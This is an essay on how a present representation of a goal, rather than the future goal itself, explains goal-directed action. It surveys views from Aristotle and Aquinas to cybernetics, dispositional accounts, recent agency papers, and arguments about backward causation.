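# How a present model of a future goal drives action, and what happens when the plan is disrupted

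## Acting now for something that has not happened yet

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour an agent carries out for the sake of some result. A person walks to a shop to buy bread, a rat presses a lever for food, and a planning program arranges a robot's movements so that a parcel ends up on a shelf. The result comes after the behaviour, an oddity that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all encounter when they study such behaviour. When the person leaves her house, the purchase has not happened yet, and if the shop has sold out it never will. Still, the natural answer to "why did she go out?" is "to buy bread". Philosophers call this a *teleological explanation*, meaning one that explains behaviour by what it is for.

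Much of the puzzle comes from the word "goal", which people use for two different things. The *goal state* is the state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about. Here that is having bread in the kitchen, which may never happen. The *goal representation* is whatever inside the agent now stands for the goal state and guides its choice of action. Only the goal representation exists when she puts on her coat. So "her goal made her go out" is either a remark about her present state of mind or a claim of backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one.

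A person who wants bread also needs a *world model* to decide where to go. A world model is information about how the world is and how it would change under different actions, such as where the shop is, when it opens, and that money buys bread. Even a half-remembered opening time counts. A *prediction* is what follows from an action according to the agent's world model, and it can be wrong.

### The walker and the shop

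Suppose she wants bread every day, goes out whenever she believes the shop is open, and stays in whenever she believes it is shut. Whatever she believes, the shop may actually be open or shut.

| She believes the shop is | The shop is in fact | Does she set out? | Does she get the bread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | yes | yes |
| open | shut | yes | no |
| shut | open | no | no |
| shut | shut | no | no |

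In every row, her belief determines whether she sets out. The two middle rows show this most clearly, because her belief there doesn't match the facts. To get the bread, she needs both the belief that leads her to set out and a shop that is actually open.

Over 100 days, the shop closes without notice on 10, and she can't know in advance which 10. She sets out on all 100 days and comes home with bread on 90. If the purchase caused her to leave the house, she would have set out only 90 times, because on the other 10 days there was no purchase.

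In the reverse case, the shop opens on all 100 days, but on 10 of them a neighbour wrongly tells her it is shut, and she believes him. She sets out 90 times and buys bread each time, so the bread total is the same as before. But she sets out ten fewer times because her model has changed, whereas in the first case the world changed, her model did not, and she set out as often as usual. Experimenters who want to know what drives an action can likewise change either the outcome or the agent's model while leaving the other alone.

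The example assumes that her belief causes her action, so it is not evidence about real agents. Whether people, rats or programs resemble her is an empirical question.

It does show why the puzzle is so easy to miss. Her departures and purchases go together ninety times in a hundred because both depend on the shopkeeper's routine. He has kept the same hours for years, which is why she believes the shop will be open today and why he turns up to open it. Someone watching from across the street would see this pattern almost every day, and might well suspect that the purchases cause her to set out.

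Suppose the shopkeeper also closes every Sunday, and she knows this. Over 100 weeks, she stays at home on the 100 Sundays and sets out on the other 600 days. If he fails to open on one in ten of those other days, she finds the shop open 540 times and shut 60 times. Her behavior therefore matches the state of the shop on 640 days out of 700, about 91%, even though the shop's later state has no influence on whether she sets out. A better model makes the match closer. If the shopkeeper starts telephoning her early on every morning when he means to stay shut, the match becomes perfect. The call is still what keeps her at home, and she would stay at home even if he called by mistake.

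### Plans, disruptions and replanning

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a policy, that will lead to the goal state according to the agent's model. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may meet. Her plan is to go down the hill, cross the bridge, go into the shop and return home. A *disruption* is any change that stops the current plan from leading to the goal state, whether or not the agent has noticed the change.

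Suppose a woman plans at breakfast to go to a shop. The shopkeeper goes home ill at ten o'clock, and the woman leaves her house at five past and reaches the locked door at twenty past. Her plan was already hopeless when she set out, but for fifteen minutes she carries it out exactly as she would have if the shop were open, because she doesn't know it has closed.

*Replanning* means changing the plan after a disruption, and she can begin only once she finds the door locked. She may change part of the old plan, for instance by walking on to the next shop along the same road. Or she may make a new plan from where she stands, such as going home to bake. She replans in response to news of a disruption, and that news can be late or false. On days when the neighbour misinforms her, she drops a plan that would have worked.

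### Three claims that are easy to run together

The walker makes it tempting to draw a large conclusion about goals in general. There are really three conclusions here:

1. The future goal state does not cause the act.
2. A present representation of the goal state does.
3. Every goal-directed system has such a representation.

If a future purchase of bread does not cause a woman's walk to the shop, something else does, but it need not be a representation of bread. People who accept that future events cannot cause present actions often overlook this. After ten years of going out at nine, she may go from habit, and a habit triggered by the clock requires no thought of the loaf.

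The fact that a goal representation drives her doesn't show that one drives everything that reliably reaches an end. In *Man's Ultimate End*, a question in his *Summa theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives the example of an arrow, which tends toward a target because an archer aims it. The archer represents the target, but the arrow has no cognition of it. In evolution, there isn't even an archer. Robert Pasnau, in a chapter of Perler's *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001), uses the example of giraffes, whose long necks are explained by the past and present success of long-necked giraffes at eating from high branches. The explanation involves no future meal and no thought of one. Ruth Millikan and Larry Wright, two modern philosophers of function, would both count it as a standard case of teleological explanation. One could object that a neck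 merely has a function and pursues nothing. But then the claim that a representation drives everything goal-directed depends on what one is willing to call goal-directed, which is a reason to keep it separate from the claim about the future.

Different findings would count against each of the three claims. If an act varied with what happened afterwards, while everything up to the act stayed the same, that would count against the claim that the future goal state does no causing. If an agent came to represent the outcome quite differently and acted just as before, then its representation of the outcome was not driving that act, though it might still drive others. A single system that competently pursued a goal without any internal representation of it would refute the claim that all such systems have one, but would not affect the other two claims.

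### Final causes from Aristotle to Spinoza

The question of how a future goal can explain a present action is old, and so are most of the answers to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* sets out the four kinds of answer Aristotle recognised to a why-question: what a thing consists of, its form, the source of the change, and the end for which something happens. In his example, health is the end of walking. Later writers call this kind of end a *final cause*.

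Aristotle thought that something can serve an end without any thought of that end. In the second book of his *Physics*, he calls it absurd to deny purpose in nature just because we do not observe an agent deliberating, and he remarks that art does not deliberate either. Lin (2006), in *Teleology and Human Action in Spinoza*, calls this view "unthoughtful teleology". It is an early rejection of the idea that every goal-directed thing represents its goal.

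When Aristotle explains how an animal starts moving, though, he comes close to the account of the walker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) describes three stages in the simplest case. The animal perceives something that it desires. Its body reacts by heating, or by chilling if the thing is painful, and this reaction is the bodily side of desire. The heat or cold then works through the body until the limbs move. Memory, anticipation or reasoning can replace perception in the first stage. On this reading, the animal's awareness of the desired object is what first moves it, rather than the external object itself. Aristotle's text supports this reading, since he writes that the object of desire imparts motion "by being apprehended by thought or mental representation", although some readers have taken him to mean the external object.

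Aquinas raises the objection to his own view that an end cannot be a cause, because a cause comes first and an end comes last. He replies in *Man's Ultimate End* that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and in that sense has the character of a cause. Pasnau denies that Aquinas meant this as a concession that only the thought of the end causes anything, though a modern reader will hear it that way. Aquinas says outright elsewhere that the end is a cause, even though it contributes only through the agent's thoughts.

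According to Pasnau, the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna gives the fuller account of how a goal can cause action before it exists. If you set out to meet a friend, the meeting does not yet exist in reality, but Avicenna holds that it exists in your soul and, as it exists there, is a cause. For this to be literally true, the meeting in your mind and the meeting in the street must somehow be the same thing, which is a lot to assume. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham dropped that assumption. He pointed out that a person who walks for her health wants real health, not health as it exists in her soul. He argued instead that something that does not exist can still be a cause, since it can be loved and desired and so, he thought, can move us to act.

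John Buridan, writing within a decade or so of Ockham, gave the answer that most people would give now, that the desire for a goal causes the action. When an old woman says she is going to the market for the sake of buying a tunic, Buridan takes this as shorthand for saying that she wants to buy a tunic and that this desire is why she goes. He argues that nothing is a cause unless its effect depends on it in some way. A doctor's desire to heal Socrates does not depend on Socrates' getting well, which may be impossible, so the recovery cannot be the cause of the desire. The same is true of the first run of shop days, when every departure took place even though ten purchases did not.

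Pasnau judges that Buridan has a better argument than Ockham, and on the question of causes it is hard to disagree. He also describes two ways out of the problem. One is to say that the doctor is moved by health in general, an abstract ideal that the doctor can grasp whether or not Socrates recovers, but this requires explaining what such ideals are and how they exist. The other is to give up the claim that ends are causes and keep them as explanations, which assumes much less. "She went for bread" can be a good explanation of the walk because it tells us what she had in mind, even though the bread did not cause the walk.

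By the seventeenth century final causes were under general attack, and people remember Spinoza's attack most. In a passage that Pasnau quotes, he complains that the doctrine "turns Nature completely upside down" because it treats causes as effects and effects as causes. He seems much milder about human beings. In the appendix to Part 1 of the *Ethics*, he writes that people always act for an end, namely their own advantage. In the preface to Part 4, he takes almost exactly Buridan's position, using the example of a house. He writes that calling habitation the final cause of a house means only that somebody, thinking of the conveniences of household life, had a desire to build one, and that this desire "is really the efficient cause".

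Jonathan Bennett, a twentieth-century interpreter, thinks that Spinoza's principles commit him to a more radical view. As Lin reports it, beliefs and desires may explain what people do, but not by virtue of what they are about. This would rule out what Viljanen (2010), in *Causal Efficacy of Representational Content in Spinoza*, calls "thoughtful teleology", the kind found in conscious beings who have thoughts of future states. Part of Bennett's motive is that merely denying that future events can be causes would be a lot of fuss over a very minor target. Pasnau answers that the target was not minor, because serious medieval philosophers, including Ockham, had defended that idea. Lin answers Bennett by pointing to Spinoza's own psychology, which is full of principles such as that we strive to bring about whatever we imagine will lead to joy. Bennett knows these passages and holds that Spinoza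 was inconsistent in writing them.

Whoever is right about Spinoza, Bennett's distinction matters to the claim that a present representation causes the act. A letter lying on a kitchen scale has a meaning, but only its weight moves the needle. Perhaps the state in the walker's head that gets her out of the house also acts independently of its meaning. We can test this by changing what the state represents, for example by telling her that the shop has moved to the other end of the village. If she now turns left at her gate instead of right, her behaviour tracks the content of her model, unlike the needle, which does not respond to what the letter says. A follower of Bennett can still insist that the news changed her brain as well as her beliefs, and that only the change in her brain made her turn. But both sides expect her to turn left, so they disagree only about how to describe the cause.

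## The philosophical argument from goals that are never reached

When someone walks to a shop that is shut, the purchase never happens, so it is hard to believe that the purchase caused the walk. Such cases are also a problem for accounts of goals that don't appeal to the future. Much of the modern discussion grew out of one such account, by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer who wanted to describe purpose without looking inside the thing that has it.

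### Steering towards a target

Scientists had taken teleology to mean a cause that comes later than its effect. They rightly rejected that idea, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, thought they had also discarded the useful concept of purpose. The three proposed to keep purpose and leave questions of causality aside. They studied only an object's inputs and outputs, and left out its inner structure, because they wanted one analysis that would fit both a cat and a torpedo, which are built very differently.

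"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement is not directed towards a final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose.

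They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between a device's present state and its goal controls what it does next, in a way that tends to close the gap. In their example, a machine steers towards a moving lamp by the direction and strength of the light. A snake's strike at a frog does not work this way, because it is over too quickly for new information about the frog to correct it.

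The "signals from the goal" that Rosenblueth and colleagues write of are light from a lamp that exists now, so they don't involve backward causation. The goal state is the machine's collision with the lamp, which may never happen. They describe a machine that overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more widely the closer a glass of water gets to his mouth, until the water spills.

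A machine can be guided by a lamp using only the light that reaches it now. A cat chasing a mouse is harder to explain because, as Rosenblueth and colleagues point out, it runs to where the mouse is going to be, not to where it is now. The cat can't yet see the mouse there, so it has to work out the place from what it has already seen. They accept that a machine that did this would need a structure able to interpret light as well as a sensor to detect it. The inner organisation that they had set aside therefore becomes important again when behaviour depends on a prediction.

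### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to most of these definitions. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever the things around it moved. They had also not defined "correlation". In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, so a slate that slides off a roof is correlated with the doorstep it lands on.

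Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without relying on human purposes. A torpedo that misses a ship and sinks reaches a final condition, at rest on the seabed. We say its goal was the ship because we know that people build torpedoes to hit ships.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same October issue of Philosophy of Science (1950). They insisted that we must be able to recognise purpose from the act, regardless of what the actor is made of or what its maker intended. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) recounts one of their examples, a weapon organised so that it seeks out innocent people, though its designer never intended it to kill them. The example is a fair answer to the idea that a machine's goals are really its maker's, because the designer's intention doesn't settle what the weapon pursues. It doesn't help with the torpedo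 on the seabed, where the question is how to tell from the act alone what the goal was.

They also complained that Taylor had not said what he took purpose to be. In a rejoinder, he admitted this and explained that an agent behaves purposefully when it desires something and believes that what it is doing will bring that thing about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he believed it would hold, even though he had never thought about the chair. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had already proposed a similar idea in 1917, provisionally defining purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation.

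Taylor's and Perry's accounts both put inside the agent what Rosenblueth and colleagues left out. It is hard to see what difference this makes when the agent reaches its goal, because we can look at what it got.

### The missing goal-object problem

Philosophers call the difficulty about unreached goals the *missing goal-object problem*. The argument behind it has three premises.

1. Some behaviour is directed at a goal state that never comes about.
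2. A state that never comes about cannot cause anything.
3. Behaviour that misses its goal has the same kind of cause as behaviour that reaches it.

Conclusion: the goal state does not cause goal-directed behaviour, even when the agent reaches the goal.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second also has few opponents now, though William of Ockham would have rejected it, since he thought that something non-existent could move us by being loved. Tugby, in *Teleology*, relies on the second premise when he defends talk of functions against the charge of backward causation. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no later cutting that could affect the knife.

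Those two premises cover only the failures, and the third extends the conclusion to the successes. It is plausible because a failed hunt and a successful one can be alike in every detail until the last second. It would be strange if a future meal drove the successful hunt and something else drove the failed one. A determined believer in backward causation could still claim this, and should therefore challenge the third premise.

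The argument leaves a puzzle about what makes the failed hunt a hunt for a mouse, given that no mouse was involved.

### A cat at an empty mousehole

The philosophers who took up the approach of Rosenblueth and colleagues, chiefly R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, tried to define goal-directedness by two patterns in behaviour. In Tugby's summary, a system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on a causal path to the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from any corner of a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey dodges.

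Nagel's favourite example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If you drink a lot, the kidneys take more water out, and if you sweat, the muscles release more water into the blood. This description doesn't mention purposes, and a physiologist can check all of it.

Both definitions give the wrong result when the system fails to reach its goal. Plasticity requires the system to achieve the outcome, so a falcon that never catches anything is not plastic with respect to catching prey. Persistence requires it to stay on a path to the outcome, and a falcon chasing prey it cannot catch is not on such a path. Braithwaite and Nagel could say that similar falcons have succeeded in the past. But that reply fails when no system of the kind has ever reached the goal, as with a machine that always overshoots its lamp. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial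 and success" theories and complained that they ignore behaviour aimed at goals that nobody reaches.

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher of science, considered the obvious fix, dropping the requirement that the system ever reach the goal. He imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but if it need not succeed, its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is after a bird. Scheffler called this the *difficulty of multiple goals*. We can use the outcome to identify the goal only when the system succeeds.

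Successful outcomes don't reliably show that a system has a goal either. A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it returns to the bottom from any direction, and persistent, because it does so after any nudge. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* considers several extra conditions that might exclude the marble. Nagel, for instance, required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau answers one version of this requirement with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Two independent variables, gravity and temperature, govern the pendulum, but nobody thinks it has a goal.

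Bedau replies that if we accept that marbles and pendulums have goals, broken systems will have the wrong ones. A faulty thermostat set to 20 degrees might hold a room at 30. It does so plastically and persistently, so by this standard its goal is 30 and it is working perfectly.

### If a mouse had appeared

When a cat crouches at a hole and no mouse comes out, its behavior can still be explained by what the cat would have done if one had. Andrew Woodfield, in a 1976 book on teleology, saw that a follower of Braithwaite would naturally turn next to this idea. On this view, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it by persistent means. The definition no longer depends on what the cat actually gets, and it still contains no word such as "goal" or "intention".

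Tugby shows that this version fails in both directions. One failure is that it implies some agents lack goals they actually have. Suppose that if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would at that moment offer the cat some salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would then forget the mouse, so the conditional is false, even though the cat is crouching there for a mouse now. Nissen had made the same point with a man who truly means to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

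The definition also implies that agents have goals they don't have. Scheffler observed that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't make getting cream the goal of its crouching.

Philosophers met the same difficulties, mostly later, when they tried to define *dispositions*, which are properties such as fragility. On a simple definition, a wire is live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so that the wire is live until then even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis proposed adding that the object must keep the relevant inner property for long enough. For the cat, this means that if a mouse appeared and the cat kept its present psychological state for long enough, it would catch the mouse. This solves the salmon case, but the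 definition now refers to the cat's psychological state, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to do without.

Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey suggests that even this isn't enough. The bird is trying to kill, but it systematically misses its target and only wounds it, so both what it does and what it would do suggest that wounding is its goal. Tugby adds that the prey's shadows might be confusing the bird, in which case nothing inside the bird has changed and Lewis's repair does not apply. A proviso that there be no obstacles is hard to specify, because nobody can list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is just whatever stops the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. Tugby finds the record of attempts discouraging but does not claim to have proved that no version can work.

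These conditionals all change the world outside the cat, but changing what the cat has seen is more revealing. If the cat would walk away after watching the last mouse leave the hole, its crouching there depends on an expectation about mice, and neither the salmon nor the cream changes that. The test isn't conclusive, since a cat that expected a vole might behave the same way, but experimenters have ways of finding out which outcome an animal expects.

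### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby prefers to stop trying to define goal-directedness in terms of behaviour. Many philosophers now treat dispositions as real properties, or *powers*, that do not reduce to conditionals about what would happen. On this view, a glass's fragility makes it true that the glass would usually break if dropped. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is also a power, which complex systems have and show through plastic and persistent behaviour.

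This view can account for failure, because a power is a power to do something even if it is never exercised. A glass that sits unbroken in a cupboard for a century is fragile the whole time. Similarly, the cat's state could be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse comes.

Tugby concedes that the view has trouble with impossible goals. People spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians have since proved cannot be done. It is odd to credit those people with a power to do it. A desire is easier to understand here, since a person can want something impossible if she doesn't know that it is impossible.

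It is also unclear how much the power view explains. If we say that the cat has a power directed at mice, we claim that its being directed at mice is a real fact about it. We don't explain what in the cat makes it so, or what we would have to change to direct it at birds instead. Tugby allows that such powers may rest on lower-level ones. If the cat's power rests on what it remembers and expects, the power view is compatible with the view that a goal representation drives the cat, and may only describe the same state more abstractly.

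### A program, or something like a desire

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that for the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved program inside the organism guides it there. By "program" he meant mainly instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. A salmon returns to the stream where it hatched because it carries such a program. The program exists before the journey begins, so this explanation involves no backward causation. A bear that eats the salmon halfway does not change what the program was for.

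Nagel objected that Mayr's account would count the knee reflex as goal-directed, and that nobody can observe the program, so we must be judging goals by something else. Okasha rightly dismisses the second objection because it confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. But Okasha too finds the idea of a genetic program questionable.

Mayr's account also requires the program to encode the goal, but a set of instructions doesn't have to do that. You can reach a shop by following the directions "Turn left at the gate, walk for ten minutes, go in at the green door", which contain no reference to the shop. If the road is closed, you can't work out from those directions whether to look for another way to the same shop, a different shop, or another green door. To find a new route to the same goal, an agent needs something that specifies the goal as well as the steps.

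Desires specify ends and can go unsatisfied, so a cat at an empty mousehole still counts as hunting a mouse because it wants one. Woodfield built his own account on this. He argued that our core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

Nagel objected with the example of a tadpole. He considered its growth into a frog clearly goal-directed, but saw no useful sense in which the genetic material responsible for that growth resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks Nagel has a strong case about tadpoles. Tugby has a similar worry about simple systems in general, which he thinks can hardly be said to literally represent their goals.

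This objection counts heavily against the claim that every goal-directed system has a goal representation, but it doesn't affect the claim that the cat has one. Woodfield could concede that the tadpole has no goal representation and still hold that the cat has one, but he would then have to say that development is goal-directed only by a loose comparison with us. A thermostat is harder to classify. Its dial setting represents a temperature that the room may never reach, and it guides the heating, so in a minimal sense the setting is a goal representation. But it is nothing like a desire, and a thermostat has no beliefs about how heating works.

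### Success in the past

Larry Wright explained functions by their history, without appealing to future events or to a mind. In his 1973 definition, which Tugby quotes, the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, the cat crouches at the hole because crouching at holes has yielded mice before, either for this cat or for its ancestors. This explanation holds even if there is no mouse today, because it relies on mice caught in the past.

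That covers most failures, since most come after a history of success. It doesn't cover someone who tries to build a perpetual motion machine, because no such attempt has ever succeeded. Wright could say that trying things has generally worked for people. But that is equally true of someone trying to turn lead into gold, so we can't use it to determine which of the two someone is attempting.

Wright gave an example that separates a behaviour's present goal from its history. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. According to Wright, the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with artificial lamps can show, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but the goal still differs from the function. If someone shines a lamp into the tank, the plankton respond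 to the light, whatever has happened to the predators. The past benefit explains why there are plankton that respond to light, but it isn't what they respond to.

Wright's successors have also turned to goals. Capraru defends the historical theory of function but adds a clause about contributing to a goal, partly to keep the theory from ascribing too many functions or too few. An account of goals that draws on that theory would then risk being circular.

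### Do purposes have to be causes?

People who explain the cat's crouching by its desire usually mean that the desire causes the crouching. The standard argument for this comes from Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to see a film and also wants to get away from his relatives, and going to the cinema would do both. If he goes only to escape his relatives, his wish to see the film was a reason to go, but not the reason he went. Davidson asks what the difference could be, if not that one wish caused him to go and the other did not.

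Later theories of belief, desire and intention commonly assume that an agent's inner state causes its action, an assumption that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) traces to this paper. Scott Sehon and G. F. Schueler disagree, holding that purposes explain actions without causing them. On their view, "the man went in order to escape" states the aim of his going. We identify that aim by asking which one makes the best sense of what he did, given what he believed, rather than by looking for an inner event that set him moving. The explanation can be true even if he failed, because "in order to escape" doesn't imply that he escaped.

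One argument in their favour goes back to Norman Malcolm, whose *The Conceivability of Mechanism* imagines a complete theory of bodily movement that deduces each movement from the state of the nervous system. Such a theory could explain a man's walk across a room without mentioning his purpose. If it included all the causes, his purpose would not be one of them. Yet he surely crossed the room for some purpose. A causal theorist can reply that the theory does include the purpose, but describes it as a state of his brain. That reply requires mental states to be brain states, or at least to depend on them closely enough to share their effects.

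Being caused by a desire is not enough to give an action a purpose. Davidson himself later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go in order to be rid of the man. So the causal theorist must add that the desire causes the movement in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is.

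Sehon replies to Davidson's question that we can tell the man's purpose from what he would have done in other circumstances. If the relatives had cancelled, he would have stayed at home, and if the film had been sold out, he would have gone out anyway. This distinguishes the wish to escape from the wish to see the film well enough. But a causal theorist will say that these conditionals are true because the wish to escape caused him to go, and that such conditionals can be false even when the purpose is real, as in the example of the cat and the salmon. Opponents of the causal theory then need some further fact about the man, as he is now, that makes it true that he went in order to escape. The causal theorist can point to the wish that caused him to go, which seems a real advantage over opponents who have no candidate, though the climber example shows that this answer is incomplete. On the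 missing goal-object problem, both sides agree that an escape that never happened cannot explain why he went.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

All of these accounts assume that there is a fact about what the cat's goal is. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel, despite their differences, both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their theories against those cases. Two papers from 2025 question whether there is any such fact about goals.

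In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions for being an agent. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call these four choices a reference frame. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having the goal of doing so.

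They also use a result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the rewards the agent is pursuing. The hypothesis that every outcome is worth nothing to the agent always fits, because any action would then count as the best available. This is Scheffler's difficulty in mathematical form, and it arises even when the agent succeeds. To exclude this hypothesis, researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

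Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar view using the example of a mouse in a maze. A measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 treats behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that the agent is pursuing the goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads for the cheese scores high, while one that wanders at random scores low. But when there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so every mouse scores zero and the measure cannot distinguish one that is searching hard from one that is wandering.

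This is the same problem as the empty mousehole, and it arises partly because the calculation uses the maze as it actually is. If we used the maze as the mouse believes it to be, with cheese in the far corner, a mouse that ran to that corner would score higher than one that wandered. But we would then need to know what the mouse believes, and we may not be able to infer that from its route alone.

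Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking for goals inside a system is also difficult. Different systems may realise the same goal in very different ways, and a mouse may look for something yellow without having any notion of cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the test gives only weak support for this. The networks sorted data points and did not pursue anything, and the program's failure to find a difference does not show that none exists.

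Bedau had already argued against one version of the view that goals depend on the observer, in which a system has a goal only if people take an interest in it. Goals would then depend on the existence of human beings, undiscovered creatures would have no goals, and a person who cared deeply about a marble's return to the bottom of its bowl would thereby give the marble a goal. The first two objections do little harm to Abel and colleagues, whose frames are sets of principles that one could apply to creatures nobody has met. The third is more of a problem for them because they call the choice of frame arbitrary, and an arbitrary choice could be a frame that gives the marble a goal. They do suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, but if some frames explain better than others, the choice is not arbitrary.

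Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. Even if they are right and only a convention decides whether the cat counts as an agent with a goal, the choice of frame doesn't affect whether the cat stays at the hole or walks away after watching the last mouse leave.

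## Could the future event itself be a cause?

The missing goal-object argument applies to successful errands only if they have the same kind of cause as failed ones. Someone who believes in backward causation can deny this and claim that, on a successful errand, the purchase at 9:20 helped cause the walker to leave the house at 9:00. So we need to know what backward causation would involve and whether anyone could test for it.

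### What backward causation would require

David Hume defined a cause as an object "followed by another", which readers take to mean followed in time. On that definition, an effect that precedes its cause is a contradiction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) explains that a defender of backward causation only needs some other way to tell causes from effects. One possible test is to manipulate each event. If switching A on and off changes B, but switching B on and off doesn't change A, then A is the cause. This test doesn't depend on which came first, so it leaves open whether a cause could come after its effect.

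David Lewis's proposal works less well. He proposed that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. For example, without a hard frost in the night, there would be no ice on the lake this morning. But it also seems true that if there were no ice this morning, there would have been no hard frost, so we can't use the simple version of the proposal to determine which caused which. Lewis usually judges such conditionals by holding history fixed up to the time of the supposed cause. That excludes backward causation from the start, because the earlier effect is part of that fixed history.

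The future event would also have to exist. *Presentists* hold that only present events exist, while *growing block* theorists hold that past events do too. *Eternalists* hold that past, present and future events all exist, each at its own time, much as distant cities exist in their own places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that backward causation requires eternalism, since a cause has to exist to have an effect. Presentists face a similar problem with ordinary causes, which on their view no longer exist when their later effects occur.

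Backward causation would not mean changing the past. If the purchase caused the nine o'clock departure, there was only ever that one departure, and the purchase is part of the reason it happened. Similarly, we think of present actions as helping to make the future what it will be, not as replacing one future with another.

The laws of nature would have to allow the influence too. Many basic laws work equally well in both directions of time. Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, for example, have solutions in which waves spread out from a source and others in which they converge on a point. But a process that looks reversed need not have a later cause. If you drop a large ring flat onto a pond, the ripples inside it converge on the middle, and their cause is still the earlier splash.

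The walker can't buy bread at the shop unless she goes out, so if the purchase caused her departure, each would be a cause of the other. The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that such causal loops are impossible. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample, an imaginary world in which A occurs in seven-eighths of the cases where B occurs and in half of the cases where it doesn't, and the same holds for B given A. Each event then makes the other more probable, which is what Mellor required of a cause. But any two correlated events do the same, including a falling barometer and a storm, so the example proves less than it seems to. Still, a loop can be a poor explanation even if it isn't a contradiction. This loop is consistent both with her going out and buying bread and with her staying in and buying none, and her belief about the shop, rather than anything in the loop, determines which happens.

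### The bilking argument

In 1954 Antony Flew argued, against Michael Dummett, that the idea of an effect preceding its cause is contradictory. Two years later Max Black gave the opposition its best-known argument. To bilk is to cheat, and the *bilking argument* imagines cheating an effect of its supposed cause. In Black's example, Houdini calls heads or tails a minute before somebody tosses a coin, and he is nearly always right. We might suspect that the later toss causes the earlier call. Black's test goes like this:

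1. Wait until Houdini has called heads.
2. Then stop the toss, or lay the coin down with tails showing.
3. If you succeed, the call has happened without the toss that supposedly caused it, so that toss was not its cause.
4. If you fail, and everyone who ever tries this fails, something must explain the failures.

Any one failure might have an ordinary explanation, such as a sneeze at the wrong moment. But if a thousand people all sneezed at the wrong moment, we would want a law that explained it. Black added that if nobody can prevent the toss once Houdini has called, the toss is not independent of the call, which would suggest that the call influences the toss.

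Defenders have replied that a successful intervention is evidence only about that one trial. When nobody interferes, the toss might still cause the call. Ordinary causes can behave like this. For example, a light may stay on after you disconnect one switch because another switch is also on. Brian Garrett has suggested that preventing the toss could itself cause the earlier call. These replies keep backward causation consistent, but if Houdini makes the same calls whether or not a toss follows, we no longer have a reason to think that the toss contributes anything.

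### What the agent can know beforehand

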